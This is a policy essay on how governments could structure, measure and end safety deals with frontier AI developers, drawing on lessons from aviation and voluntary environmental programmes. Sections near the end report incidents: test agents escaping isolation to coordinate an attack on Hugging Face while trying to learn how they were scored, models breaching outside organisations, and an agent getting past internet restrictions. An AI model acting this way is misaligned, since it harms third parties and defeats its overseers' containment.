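Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheap compute lets each developer quadruple the amount it uses for both kinds of work. Performance doubles. If θ is 1, the extra safety work just offsets the added difficulty, so the safety score stays at 4 and the developer's chance of avoiding disaster stays at 80%. If θ is 1.5, the score falls to 2.8 and the chance drops to 74%. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 85%. A developer could prevent the drop by giving safety a larger share of its compute, but competition keeps it from shifting enough.

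Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, and it probably differs between dangers. More capable models did worse on the weapons-knowledge benchmark that Ren and colleagues examined, which suggests that θ is high for that danger. If so, offering every developer cheap compute or power could increase the risk even as their safety budgets grow.

The government could instead subsidise only one developer. In one of Jensen's examples, one developer is twice as productive as its rival at improving performance, and whoever gets the subsidy pays half price for compute. When θ is moderately high, it is safest to subsidise the leader, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it, whereas subsidising the laggard narrows the gap and makes both cut corners. When θ is very high, it is safest to subsidise neither. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the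 laggard, because a wider gap would push the laggard to neglect safety.

An enormous subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can hardly compete and the favoured company can be careful without losing its lead. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake would keep rushing even without rivals, and the government would have created a monopoly that it then had to regulate.

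In the model, a careful developer is one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful developer is better than subsidising the rival, but Jensen found this reliably only when only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two differ less, subsidising the careful developer can backfire. The percentages in this example are invented, but they follow the reasoning in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary. Suppose the careful developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and its rival 85%, so the chance that both avoid it is 76.5%. With a subsidy, the careful developer reaches 92%, but the rival takes more risks to keep up and falls to 80%, which lowers the joint chance to 73.6%. If the rival got the subsidy instead, it might relax and reach 88%, while the careful developer, which dislikes taking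 risks, slipped only to 89%. The joint chance would then rise to 78.3%.

The model leaves out conditions, which matter more than anything else in a safety deal. Its developers get their discount whatever they do with it. According to Jensen's summary, a discount for passing a safety audit would probably work much better. Even then, a developer can spend any money left over after the safety work on training. The hypothetical developer has nothing left over at the earlier price of $200 million for $320 million of new safety spending, but it could use part of the $280 million windfall from the $600 million liability shield to race harder. When rivals are close behind, the relief should be worth less to the developer than the new safety work costs.

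The developers in Jensen's model also need only compute, not staff or data. They each choose once, at the same time, and know each other's beliefs. None can enter or leave the race, whereas real developers can decline a deal, work from another country or start up after the government has signed the deal.

### The developers outside

A voluntary scheme appeals least to careless developers, because they would have to spend the most to qualify. Suppose the government offers relief worth $350 million a year, and three developers would have to spend $50 million, $320 million and $700 million a year on new safety work to qualify. The first two join. The third declines, and it even benefits if the scheme has made a law less likely. To get it to join, the government needs a default rule for non-participants that would cost this developer more than the $350 million a year that the relief doesn't cover.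 The EU does something similar on a small scale when it sends more requests for information to companies that refuse its code of practice. In the US, Congress would have to pass the default rule, so an open scheme can't fully replace legislation.

A foreign competitor may not be subject to any default rule. David Sacks argued in August that a new AI regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints", as Fortune (2026) reported. The size of the handicap depends on what the deal requires. If the invented developer took $320 million a year from its $9.7 billion of other research, and progress were proportional to spending, it would lose about 12 days of progress a year. That is a small delay unless the race is extremely close. An agreed pause, or waiting months for permission to release a model, would cause a much longer delay.

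The government can put some pressure on foreign developers through Arbel's customer tax credit, or by buying only from those that accept the same audits. Neither would do much about a model that anyone can download.

For a small entrant, the audit may cost more than the safety work. If a start-up spends $100 million a year on research and development, raising the share it spends on safety from 3% to 8% would cost $5 million, while a $5 million audit with $1 million of re-checks would cost $6 million. Large developers might support such a scheme because it would keep new competitors out.

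State laws reserve their fullest duties for companies above both the $500 million revenue threshold and the compute threshold. But a company can train a dangerous model before it has any revenue. Compute is also an imperfect guide. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, beat many frontier models at coding and maths, although it almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. It did this partly by spending longer on each answer, which training compute doesn't measure. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the compute used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

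A Senate bill introduced on September 29 uses a test of this kind for AI companies with large Pentagon contracts. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, the bill covers a contractor that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or that uses a model from a company that spent that much. Three invented companies show how the two tests differ. The first two have trained models above the compute threshold.

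| Company | Yearly revenue | AI research over three years | Fullest duties in state law | Above the $1 billion research test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with rich investors | $20 million | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| Established developer on a tight budget | $600 million | $900 million | Yes | No |
| Small company that cheaply copies a stronger model's abilities | $20 million | $60 million | No | No |

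The research test is more likely to catch the start-up, which may be the most dangerous of the three. It is also harder to cheat, because a company that understated its research to stay below the threshold would undermine its own claim for the research tax credit. Neither test catches the copyist, so a scheme also needs a rule that covers the developer of any model found to have a dangerous capability, whatever the developer's size.

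Size can then determine how the government checks a developer rather than whether the developer may join. A small company could report its own spending and face a one-in-five chance of a full audit each year. The average cost would be $1.2 million, which the government could pay.

### Agreements between rivals

A collective deal gives each member a reason to do less, even though it seems to solve the problem of outsiders. Suppose five developers each get relief worth $600 million if they jointly add $2.5 billion of safety spending, or $500 million each. If one holds back, all five lose the relief, so each should spend its share as long as it trusts the others. But if the government accepts $2 billion to allow for mistakes, one developer can spend nothing and still collect $600 million, and all five would like to be that developer. The government could solve this by withholding relief only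 from developers that miss their own $500 million target, but that would turn the collective deal into five separate ones.

Separate targets work for spending but not for speed, because a developer that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position the same way in July. That month, according to Fortune (2026), employees of leading developers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

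Competing developers that agree to slow down together might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pacing agreement could look like a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives such arrangements only partial protection.

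A safety purpose may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a protection against unsafe buildings. An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that this ruling may prevent regulators from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The antitrust risk is much smaller if each developer signs its own deal with the government and makes no agreement with its rivals.

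Developers have asked for different things. Dario Amodei wrote in a September 12 essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and the talks appeared to be more about cooperating on safety than about a slowdown. But in October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

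The authorities have mostly said no to requests for an AI antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation would keep new competitors out (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar objection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

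Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more accommodating. He suggested that existing law allows some safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the department is reportedly considering new guidance. A 2014 federal statement says that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break antitrust law, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or a prompt official opinion on specific plans.

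Guidance would not stop private lawsuits such as that of September 18, in which four subscribers to AI services claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of a subscription. Their main evidence is that the other chief executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, which is weak evidence of a pact. But even a favourable letter from the Justice Department would only describe how the department intends to use its own powers. Private plaintiffs could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses, a right that only Congress can take away.

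Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI developers share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026) reported on an effort to attach the measure to the annual defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By early November the Senate had not begun debating that bill, because a vote to start had failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

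A safety deal needs little antitrust relief. Developers can accept spending targets and audits separately, and sharing threat information is already the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. Only a coordinated slowdown clearly needs new law. If the government wants one, it would do better to set the timetable itself and apply it to every developer than to let the largest companies agree on it privately. An antitrust exemption would be the second-best choice. It should limit what the companies may discuss, require an official to attend their meetings, require a record that smaller rivals can read, and expire after a year or two.

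### When the regulator depends on the developer

Ferguson's suspicion is partly a fear of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. This can happen without bribery. An AI agency will rely on developers to explain their models and will hire specialists from them, and some of its staff will hope to return to better-paid jobs there. It will also want the companies to tell Congress that its scheme is working. A deal with one developer strengthens this dependence, because the agency's success becomes hard to separate from the company's.

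Regulators can delegate much of their checking to the companies they regulate, as has happened in aviation. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of this checking. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 people who acted on the agency's behalf, while an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

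The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

The inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, then made it considerably more powerful during development. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had found in 2019 that the FAA was not adequately aware of MCAS, and had reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work.

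In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. It also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a result he judged catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

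Regulatory capture explains only part of this. It is a good explanation for the overruling of the agency's experts, but the missing information about the MCAS software would have misled even an FAA that was independent of Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. An agency regulating AI could be misled in the same way if a developer described a new ability as a small update and nobody checked.

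Delegation also has defenders. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than a visiting inspector does, and employees who trust an official may mention a problem that a formal request would not have uncovered. This argument applies even more strongly to AI, where the developer may be the only organisation that knows how it trained a model. The six METR researchers inside Anthropic can learn things that an agency would not learn from reading published frameworks.

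People who worry about capture propose waiting periods before officials can join a company they regulated, public records of meetings, and having government staff make the important decisions. Those who value cooperation would keep company specialists involved but protect them from their managers. The law that Congress passed in December 2020 draws on both approaches. It requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, forbids managers to interfere with them, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also restricts delegation for new critical features until the agency has examined the assumptions behind them.

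Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a further safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public interest group the same information the regulator has and a seat at the negotiations, so that it can object if the regulator and the company become too friendly. For AI, the group would need security clearance, limits on what it could publish, and funding that didn't come from a developer.

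A safety deal could let the developer's own staff prepare the evidence, as long as government employees decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer reports every significant change after a test. The government would need specialists who can make that decision. Paying 20 of them $1 million a year each, more than ordinary federal pay rules would allow, would cost $20 million, a tenth of the $200 million of relief.

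## Measuring the results and ending the deal

Even a well-run deal may achieve nothing, so the government has to measure whether it makes anyone safer. The obvious method is to compare the companies that joined with those that didn't. Arbel uses a comparison like this to argue that public recognition improves safety, citing the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which the workplace safety regulator OSHA has run since 1982. Members get a flag for their site and an exemption from routine inspections. Arbel says their injury rates are about 50% below industry averages.

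### Safer companies join first

Suppose an industry has 100 workplaces. Twenty careful ones have 2 injuries a year for every 100 workers, and the other 80 have 4.5, so the industry average is 4. If the 20 careful workplaces join a new safety programme and change nothing, the regulator can still announce that members' injury rates are 50% below the industry average.

Economists call this problem self-selection. The companies that choose to join differ from the rest before the programme has any effect. In the earlier example of an open AI scheme, the developer that needed the least new safety work joined, while the one that needed the most stayed out. A year later, the first would look much safer than the second, but most of that difference would have existed before it joined.

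OSHA also deliberately selected safer workplaces, since a workplace needed a below-average injury rate to join. According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), OSHA officials considered the 50% figure the best measure of how well the programme worked. But OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme. Arbel's figure therefore shows that members have low injury rates, but not that membership lowered them.

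The rates were also unreliable. Of the sampled members with usable data, 35% had reported a different injury rate from the one OSHA's inspectors noted for the same period. One reported a rate of zero when the inspectors found 1.7. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries.

OSHA was also slow to remove members that no longer qualified. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA put five of these sites on conditional status for a year, and another five withdrew. Seventeen stayed in until their next scheduled review, including one with seven serious safety violations related to a death. OSHA was still investigating the other three. Meanwhile, the national office gave each region a yearly target for admitting new members, and the programme more than doubled in size between 2003 and 2008.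 In August 2009, OSHA's acting head ordered changes in response to GAO's criticisms (Barab (2009), in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

### Performance Track

The EPA modelled its scheme, Performance Track, on VPP. From 2000 to 2009, it gave members fewer routine inspections and let some file pollution reports less often. In return, each site had to keep a clean legal record, run an environmental management system and set itself goals beyond what the law required. The EPA called members top performers and praised the results they reported, such as using 2.87 billion fewer gallons of water.

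Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found no evidence for the EPA's sweeping claims about its Performance Track programme. The EPA collected figures only from applicants, so it could not tell whether similar companies outside the programme were doing just as well. It admitted 75% of applicants. Members also tended to choose goals that would save them money, such as using less water and energy, which they might have pursued anyway.

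Coglianese and Nash compared the sites the EPA admitted with those that it rejected or that withdrew their applications. In two of their three models, the average admitted site released about 3 million pounds less toxic material than the others. But their data ran from 1988 to 2002, and the first members joined in December 2000, so the gap is mostly evidence about which sites the EPA chose rather than how membership changed them. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the releases by the risk to human health.

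They also matched five members with five similar sites that had never applied. Toxic releases had fallen at nine of the ten sites. Five pairs are too few to measure the programme's effect, but the example shows why an agency shouldn't take credit for every improvement its members report.

A survey suggested that companies joined more for recognition than to avoid inspections. Applicants and other companies gave exemption from inspections almost the same importance (about 3.2 out of 5), but applicants rated recognition as a top performer at 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the others. Coglianese and Nash concluded that the programme attracted "extroverts", companies that liked to engage with government and the public. An AI scheme that offers mainly publicity could attract the developers that are best at public relations.

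The EPA's Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, found that only two of 30 members had met all their commitments over three years. The agency replied that many of the commitments were "stretch goals" and that members had met more than half of them. Both interpretations were defensible because the EPA had not decided in advance how many missed goals would count as failure.

### Responsible Care and 33/50

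American chemical companies tried to regulate themselves after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no target for pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices.

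Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code. Members had improved more slowly than the rest of the industry, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that they had sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products.

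However, a second test by King and Lenox, which corrected for self-selection, found no statistically significant effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this test relied on the few plants that had joined or left, and on poor data on each plant's output. They studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, using the number of employees as a rough measure of output.

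In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's raw figures, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year at plants owned by Responsible Care members and by 2.6% at others. To separate the effect of membership from the effect of the type of company that joined, they used the fact that a company joins with all its plants. For example, pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might persuade a company to join, which would also bring in its Louisiana plant for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

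With this correction, members' plants did no better on average than similar plants elsewhere, and in several versions of the analysis they polluted 7–9% more. Companies that had more difficulty cutting pollution also appeared more likely to join. Self-selection can therefore make a programme look worse than it is, as well as better.

The EPA's 33/50 programme for 17 toxic chemicals, which Maxwell and colleagues examined, also had impressive raw results. But the EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began, so it counted cuts that companies had made before they could join.

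Researchers still disagree about how much the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program reduced toxic releases. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) corrected for self-selection and found that participation significantly reduced releases. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) left out two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out by law, and much of the apparent effect disappeared. An evaluation of an AI deal should similarly exclude any improvement that another law already requires.

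### Fair comparisons with few developers

Evaluators can reduce self-selection bias by comparing companies that barely passed an entry test with companies that barely failed. If the pass mark is 80, companies that scored 79 and 81 are probably much alike, so a later difference between them is better evidence that the programme worked. This method needs dozens of applicants near the pass mark, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

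Staggered entry is more practical. The government accepts several developers and draws lots to decide who starts first, so those still waiting can be compared with those that have joined. It works poorly for rare accidents, though, because even five years of data can give only weak evidence, and few governments would wait that long for it. Suppose a deal cuts a developer's yearly chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10%, and three developers join while three others wait. After five years, there is still about a 30% chance that the members will have had at least as many incidents as the others.

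Developers could run better experiments internally. If a company runs 1,000 tests of AI agents a year, it could apply an additional safeguard in a random half of the tests and compare how often agents in each half do something outside their instructions. That would show whether the safeguard works, but not whether the deal caused the company to adopt it.

| Design | What it compares | Is it possible with six developers? |
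|---|---|---|
| Near-miss applicants | Companies just above and just below the entry standard | No |
| Staggered entry | Early members and companies that are still waiting | Yes, but only for events that happen often |
| Random tests inside a company | Similar tasks with and without a safeguard | Yes, even with one developer |
| Measures fixed in advance | Results and the targets set before signing | Yes |

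Every deal should fix its measures in advance, which takes less work than the other ways of evaluating results. Before signing, both sides should record the starting figures, the expected improvement and the result that would count as failure. This prevents the agency from redefining success after seeing the results, though it doesn't prove that the deal caused an improvement.

### What to measure

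A short set of measures can cover the investment, the developer's safety practices and the outcomes. Each quarter, the auditor would report how much new safety spending it accepted and what share of research compute went to safety. To assess practices, outsiders would test whether agents can escape the environments built to contain them, and the auditor would record how quickly staff respond to warnings from monitoring software. The outcome measures would be how often agents break their instructions in realistic trials, how long the developer takes to discover a real incident, and whether an outsider finds it first.

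The deal should penalise developers for missing or concealing incidents, rather than reward them for reporting few. A developer could report few incidents by not looking for them. Similarly, some VPP managers allegedly discouraged injury reports.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's investigation, published that August, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

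The attack took place on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had no deal of the kind proposed here, but the table gives estimates of what each measure would have shown under one.

| Measure | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
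| New safety spending | A developer in good standing |
| Safety's share of compute | A developer in good standing |
| Outside attempts to escape the test environment | A warning before the attack, if the testers tried the same route as the agents |
| Response to monitoring alerts | A warning during the attack, if the software covered messages between agents |
| Agents' behaviour in realistic trials | A possible warning, if the trials used large groups of agents |
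| Time taken to discover the incident, and who found it | A serious failure, but only afterwards |

The compute measure would have been misleading. The agents were taking part in a test for dangerous capabilities, so the deal would probably have counted the computing power they used as safety investment. OpenAI could have met a compute target partly by running the test that led to the attack.

The practice measures would have had the best chance of giving a warning in time. An outside team could have tried to pass a message between two supposedly isolated agents before the test began. That check is easy to suggest in hindsight, and a team working in June might have checked something else, so monitoring is a necessary second defence. Staff did not need to predict the attack on Hugging Face to see that tens of thousands of messages between supposedly isolated agents were a problem.

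A public list of incidents would not have helped much. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A list published at the end of June would have omitted both companies' breaches, making both developers look safer than they were.

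### When the deal should expire

Workplaces in VPP's top tier could stay as long as they met the requirements, so OSHA had to act to remove one that fell short. An AI deal should instead expire after a fixed term, such as five years, unless the government renews it. Someone other than the agency that runs the deal should evaluate it and publish the results a year before it expires. Performance Track's own annual reports were favourable, while the more critical findings came from the EPA's Inspector General and outside researchers.

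The government can also set the standard for renewal in advance. In the earlier pricing example, the public breaks even when the hypothetical developer's new safety spending prevents $550 million of harm a year. If each new dollar prevents $2 of harm, breaking even takes $275 million of new spending a year. The deal could lapse if the auditor finds less than that, even if the developer reports that it spent the full $500 million.

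Because the $2 figure is only an assumption, spending alone shouldn't be enough to renew the deal. If the developer has met its investment target but the measures of practices and outcomes haven't improved after four years, the government should let the deal expire or change what it grants relief for, without waiting for a catastrophe to prove that the spending did no good.

### When to suspend it

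Some problems can't wait for the expiry date. The government should suspend the regulatory relief automatically in any of these cases:

- The developer denies the auditor access for 30 days.
- Safety's share of compute is below the target for two quarters in a row.
- The developer fails to identify or report a serious incident within 72 hours.
- The same kind of failure happens twice within six months.

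After a death at a VPP site, OSHA always inspected the site, but a regional official decided whether to recommend that it stay in the programme. An automatic suspension would initially remove that discretion, and the deal's expert panel could then review the facts.

OpenAI would have met the third condition in July, because it took a week after the attack ended to trace the agents. It might have met the fourth in September. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other work with its most capable models. It is debatable whether this was the same kind of failure as in July, so the deal should define its categories of failure in advance.

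A developer that finds and stops a problem itself should be able to end its suspension quickly, for example as soon as outsiders have tested the repair. If the relief is worth $200 million a year, each month of suspension would cost the hypothetical developer about $17 million. A suspended developer should have to continue its safety work, since cutting safety spending just after an incident would increase the danger. If it hasn't fixed the problem within six months, the deal should end and any clawback would apply.

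### Returning to the ordinary rules

The developer needs notice before a deal expires, and a year would give it time to arrange the reporting and staff that the ordinary rules require. If a deal is suspended because of danger, relief that is easy to withdraw, such as lighter inspection, should stop immediately.

The EPA's closure of Performance Track shows both what to do and what to avoid. Lisa Jackson, who had called it one of the EPA's "window-dressing programs", became head of the agency in January 2009. She announced its end on March 16, and the formal notice took effect on May 14. On June 25, the agency told its staff to stop giving members special treatment. It removed the markers that identified members in its enforcement database, withdrew their permission to store hazardous waste for longer, and returned them to the normal schedule for inspections and reports. It also cancelled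 its agreements with state agencies.

The EPA told members they didn't have to submit their annual reports for 2008, which saved them some paperwork but gave up a final year of evidence about the programme. An AI deal should require a final audit and hold back the final payment until the developer completes it. The auditor should keep access to the records until then, even if the relief has already ended.

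The regulator should also inspect each developer soon after its deal ends, because lighter supervision may have left problems undiscovered. It therefore has to keep enough inspectors for this work while the deal is in force. If the deal covers several developers, the regulator could stagger the expiry dates to avoid inspecting them all at once.

Developers also need ordinary rules to return to when the deal ends. If Congress dropped the $700 million law in exchange for the deal, only the existing disclosure laws and liability would remain after it expired. Congress could prevent this by passing a fallback rule when it authorises the deal, which would automatically take effect for every frontier developer on the expiry date. The developer would then have a reason to earn a renewal, and officials could let a failed deal end without needing Congress to pass a new law.
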